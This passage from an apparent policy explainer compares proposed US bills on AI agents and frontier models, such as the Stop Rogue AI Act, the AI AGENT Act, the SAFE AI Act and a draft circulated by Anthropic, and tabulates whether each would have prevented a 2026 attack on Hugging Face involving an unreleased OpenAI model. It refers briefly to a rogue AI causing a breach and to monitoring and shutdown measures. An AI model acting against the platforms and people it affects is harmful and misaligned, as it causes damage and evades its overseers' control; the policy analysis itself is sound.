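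Any rule of liability would be stronger if agents were easier to identify, because harm would be easier to trace. Two bills concern identification and standards for agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations find their agents, check who built them and monitor what they do, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would have the FTC keep a registry of trusted agents, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Large platforms would have to admit independent agents, which would owe duties to their users, as Goodman (2026) explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*. The bill mainly protects online shoppers, though Davis Wright Tremaine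 (2026) note that Warner cited Hugging Face when introducing it. It would matter much more to a dispute like Amazon's with Perplexity than to a breach like Hugging Face's.

Under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, the government could ask a federal judge to block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no recently disclosed incident has caused that much harm. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

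### Would any bill have changed the outcome?

The table assumes that each bill had been fully in force before May 2026. None of them has become law.

| Bill | Latest known status | Likely effect on the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, early December 2026; one Republican backer | Best chance of preventing it; could also make OpenAI pay |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced 1 October 2026 | Might have prevented it; prosecution possible |
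| CLAIM Act | Draft, 7 October 2026 | Could have made a claim by Hugging Face easier |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, since revised | Outside reviewers might have found the weaknesses |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Faster shutdown afterwards |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced 29 September 2025 | Little, because of its rules on sale and on who may sue |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Uncertain; claims similar to the AI LEAD Act's |
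| MONITOR Act | Put forward in early December 2026 | Little for a model never meant for release |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced September 2026 | Little, unless OpenAI had applied the guidelines to its tests |
| AI AGENT Act | Introduced 21 July 2026 | None |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulating since October 2026 | Testing and security duties might have helped; the power to block a model would probably not have applied |

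The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, two years after the attack on Hugging Face.
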